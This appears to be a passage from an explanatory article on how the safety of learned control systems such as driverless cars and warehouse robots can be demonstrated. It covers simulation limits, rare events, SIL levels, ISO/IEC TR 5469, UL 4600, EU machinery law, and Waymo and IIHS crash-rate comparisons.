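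Engineers can also vary the simulator during training, a technique called domain randomisation. For example, they can draw a different floor friction, sensor error and message delay for each episode. This makes a policy less dependent on one set of assumptions, but training takes more computation, as Smith and colleagues note. The technique also covers only the variations that engineers thought to include, so varying floor friction from dry to damp does not cover an oil spill.

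### People, rare events and deliberate interference

Human behaviour is harder to simulate than brakes. Chen and colleagues note that robotics experiments on transfer from simulation to the real world usually take place in highly controlled settings with little interaction with other agents, while traffic signals face changing conditions and many road users. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not fully cover constraints involving people working with AI, and that its results may be of limited use for complex real-world applications.

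People also adapt to machines. If pedestrians learn that driverless cars always stop for them, they may step into the road more often. The cars would then have to brake in more emergencies than the designers recorded before launch, so even a perfect simulation of the earlier traffic could underestimate the risk.

A test may not include rare conditions. Suppose a worker is kneeling behind a pallet on one trip in 10,000, and the robot hits the worker half the time. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 randomly chosen test trips would never include this situation, so the test would probably record no collisions. A fleet making 100,000 trips a day would hit an average of five workers daily. Testing the situation on purpose would probably reveal the fault within a few attempts, but engineers can only do this if they think of the situation beforehand.

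Trials may also be less independent than they look. A hundred cars that drive through the same storm are all tested in the same weather, and a hundred cars that rely on one cloud service could all fail for the same reason. A day without incidents while the service is working does not show what happens when it fails, however many cars were on the road.

Random tests are even weaker evidence that a system is safe against someone who wants to cause harm. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) found in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that deliberate interference can cause policies trained for safety to violate their constraints while their performance still looks normal.

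### One dangerous failure in ten million hours

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system responding correctly. The response itself, such as braking when a scanner detects a person, is a safety function. IEC 61508, the general international standard in this field, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For functions that work continuously or that the machine needs often, each level has an upper limit on the rate of dangerous failures. The last two columns use the rule of three to show how much trouble-free operation would demonstrate that limit with 95% confidence:

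| Level | Dangerous failures, fewer than | Hours without a failure | Machine-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 |

To demonstrate SIL 3 this way, 1,000 robots would have to run the same software day and night for almost three and a half years without one dangerous failure. If an operator with 100 robots retrains the policy every week, each version collects only 16,800 hours, enough to show that it fails less than once in 5,600 hours.

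A dangerous failure does not always cause an accident. If the braking function fails while nobody is near the robot, and a self-test finds the fault within a second, nobody gets hurt. The SIL limits on dangerous failures are therefore stricter than limits of the same size on injuries would be. Each limit also applies to only one safety function, so a robot whose emergency brake meets its limit may still drop its load.

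Engineers usually calculate such figures from tests of separate parts rather than relying on trial operation alone. Suppose two channels can each stop a robot, and each fails on one demand in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together on one demand in 100 million. Establishing the figure for a single channel takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, while testing the pair as a whole would take 300 million. Testing the channels separately is enough only if their failures are independent. If 1% of each channel's failures come from a shared cause, both fail on at least one demand in a million.

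Two copies of the same neural network would not be two independent channels, because they have learned from the same data and are likely to overlook the same person. A camera with a learned detector and a laser scanner with conventional software have less in common, but fog could impair both.

### What standards and EU law ask of learned safety functions

Failure statistics work well for relays and brakes, which wear out. A software fault is present from the start and causes a failure whenever certain inputs trigger it, so for software IEC 61508 relies more on how engineers develop it. They have to specify what the software must do, trace each requirement through the design to the tests, and have others assess the result, with stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). This is difficult for a neural network because nobody specified what each weight should do. The 2010 edition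 of the standard advises against using AI to correct faults in functions at SIL 2 or above.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, directly addresses AI and functional safety. As a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no requirements that a product could pass or fail. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can apply existing safety standards to class I. Those standards are not enough for class II, but engineers can identify the properties the system needs and methods to show that it has them. No such methods are known for class III.

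The report also distinguishes between ways a machine can use AI. A learned policy that schedules trains behind a conventional interlocking is not part of the safety function, though it affects how often the interlocking rejects a route. A neural network that decides whether an obstacle is a person, and so whether to brake, is part of the safety function and needs much stronger evidence. Designers can avoid much of the difficulty by keeping the network out of the safety function, but they still have to show that the conventional part can handle any request from the learned part.

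UL 4600 is an American standard for products that operate without human supervision, with a focus on driverless vehicles. The first edition appeared in 2020 and the third in 2023. The standard requires the developer to write a safety case, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. It does not prescribe a particular test or mileage. Developers may use machine learning, but the evidence for a learned component must include evidence that the training and test data cover the conditions of use. An independent assessor then checks the argument.

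After launch, the developer also has to monitor whether the safety case's assumptions hold. If the safety case assumes that a robot brakes at less than 2 m/s² on only one stop in a million, the operator can count those stops. Ten in the first million would be a reason to act even if nobody had been hit. However, a safety case can be long and well organised and still omit a hazard such as the kneeling worker. UL 4600 lists many hazards to consider, which reduces this risk but cannot remove it.

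EU law will address some of these questions from 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. The regulation covers warehouse robots and many other machines, but generally not road vehicles. If a safety function relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", the manufacturer must involve an independent conformity-assessment body in certifying it. Autonomous machines must also stay within their defined task and area of movement. Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and these data must be kept for a year.

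The wording leaves it unclear whether the stricter procedure applies to a network that was trained in the factory and no longer changes. On one reading it would not, because such a network does not evolve. But the network's behaviour still comes from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote, which is much of what makes it hard to assess. A manufacturer can avoid the dispute by leaving the safety function to conventional software, as most of the systems described so far do.

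### Kalra and Paddock's mileage argument

For driverless cars, the usual point of comparison is the human driver. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the American research organisation RAND, asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are no more deadly. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, cars would need

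3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would need about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish safety before the cars went into service, so regulators would need other evidence too. A fleet needs far less driving to measure its rate of less serious events, such as injuries, than to measure its death rate. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough.

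### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Commercial service has since supplied the miles that a test fleet could not. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, very close to Kalra and Paddock's figure. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and publishes the underlying data:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
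|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row implies about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Even with so few crashes, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 0.029 per million miles, far below the human rate. The evidence is much weaker for deaths alone. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would be only borderline evidence of a lower rate.

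The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, did its own study. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes serious enough to require a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure.

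The two sources differ more on individual cities. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes in a small sample, while Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes. The comparisons cover different crash types and periods. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense areas tend to have more crashes.

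Waymo also adjusts for the estimated 32% of human drivers' injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which raises the human injury-crash rate by almost half. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The adjustment is reasonable because driverless companies have to report every injury crash, but Waymo acknowledges that the share of unreported crashes may vary from place to place.

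Both results are strong evidence that these cars, on these streets, crash less often than the average human driver. They don't cover everything a city might care about:

- Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so the comparison applies only to ordinary streets.
- Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, to match police data on human drivers. If a motorist swerves around a stopped taxi and hits a cyclist, that crash does not count.
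- Incidents without a collision, such as the blocked ambulance in San Francisco, do not count either. Smart Cities Dive also mentions Waymo cars that drove into flooded streets or passed stopped school buses.

*Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS figures, adds that its results apply only to the driverless vehicles it studied. Its researchers classified crashes by reading written descriptions, which will become impractical as fleets grow. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), IIHS also considers US data on driverless cars too patchy for accurate comparisons. Waymo's record is therefore not evidence that another company's cars, or a warehouse fleet with a learned policy, would be safe.

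These crash rates are also a different kind of evidence from a SIL. If Waymo's cars averaged 20 mph, their 271.3 million miles took about 13.6 million hours, less than half the 30 million clean hours in the SIL 3 row. So even the largest record of this kind could not have demonstrated a rate below one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. Waymo bases its decision that software is safe enough to release on a safety case, not on crash rates, and uses the crash record to check the decision afterwards.

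### The cost of waiting

If driverless cars are already safer than human drivers, each year of waiting for better evidence also leads to injuries. When Waymo's fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week, the company estimated that the fleet prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days. On that estimate, a one-year pause would have led to about 46 more such crashes. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head, Jonathan Adkins, complains that people have expected driverless vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

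In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), another RAND study, Kalra and Groves compared releasing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in most of their scenarios, in some cases hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

Waymo's estimate assumes that each driverless mile replaces a mile that an average person would have driven on the same streets. Miles without a passenger may not replace any such miles, and trips that people would otherwise have made by bus do not. The RAND comparison assumes that the cars are 10% safer at release, which Kalra and Paddock showed is hard to establish in advance.

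An operator can reduce this difficulty by starting with a small pilot. Suppose human drivers in a city have 100 serious crashes a year, and a driverless fleet could take over a tenth of the driving. If the fleet is twice as safe, it prevents 5 crashes a year. If it is only half as safe, it causes 10 extra. A pilot with 1% of the driving would cause about one extra crash a year in the bad case, while the operator collects data on minor injuries, which are many times more common than serious ones. The pilot would delay most of the benefit, but for much less time than testing until the effect on deaths was certain.

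The case for early release is also weaker when the existing system is already very safe. Human drivers have many crashes that a better driver could avoid, but a railway interlocking almost never lets two trains into one section, so a learned replacement could prevent very few collisions and might cause some. On a warehouse grid that people cannot enter, a better route planner mainly saves time, so a year's delay costs the operator money but is unlikely to result in any deaths.
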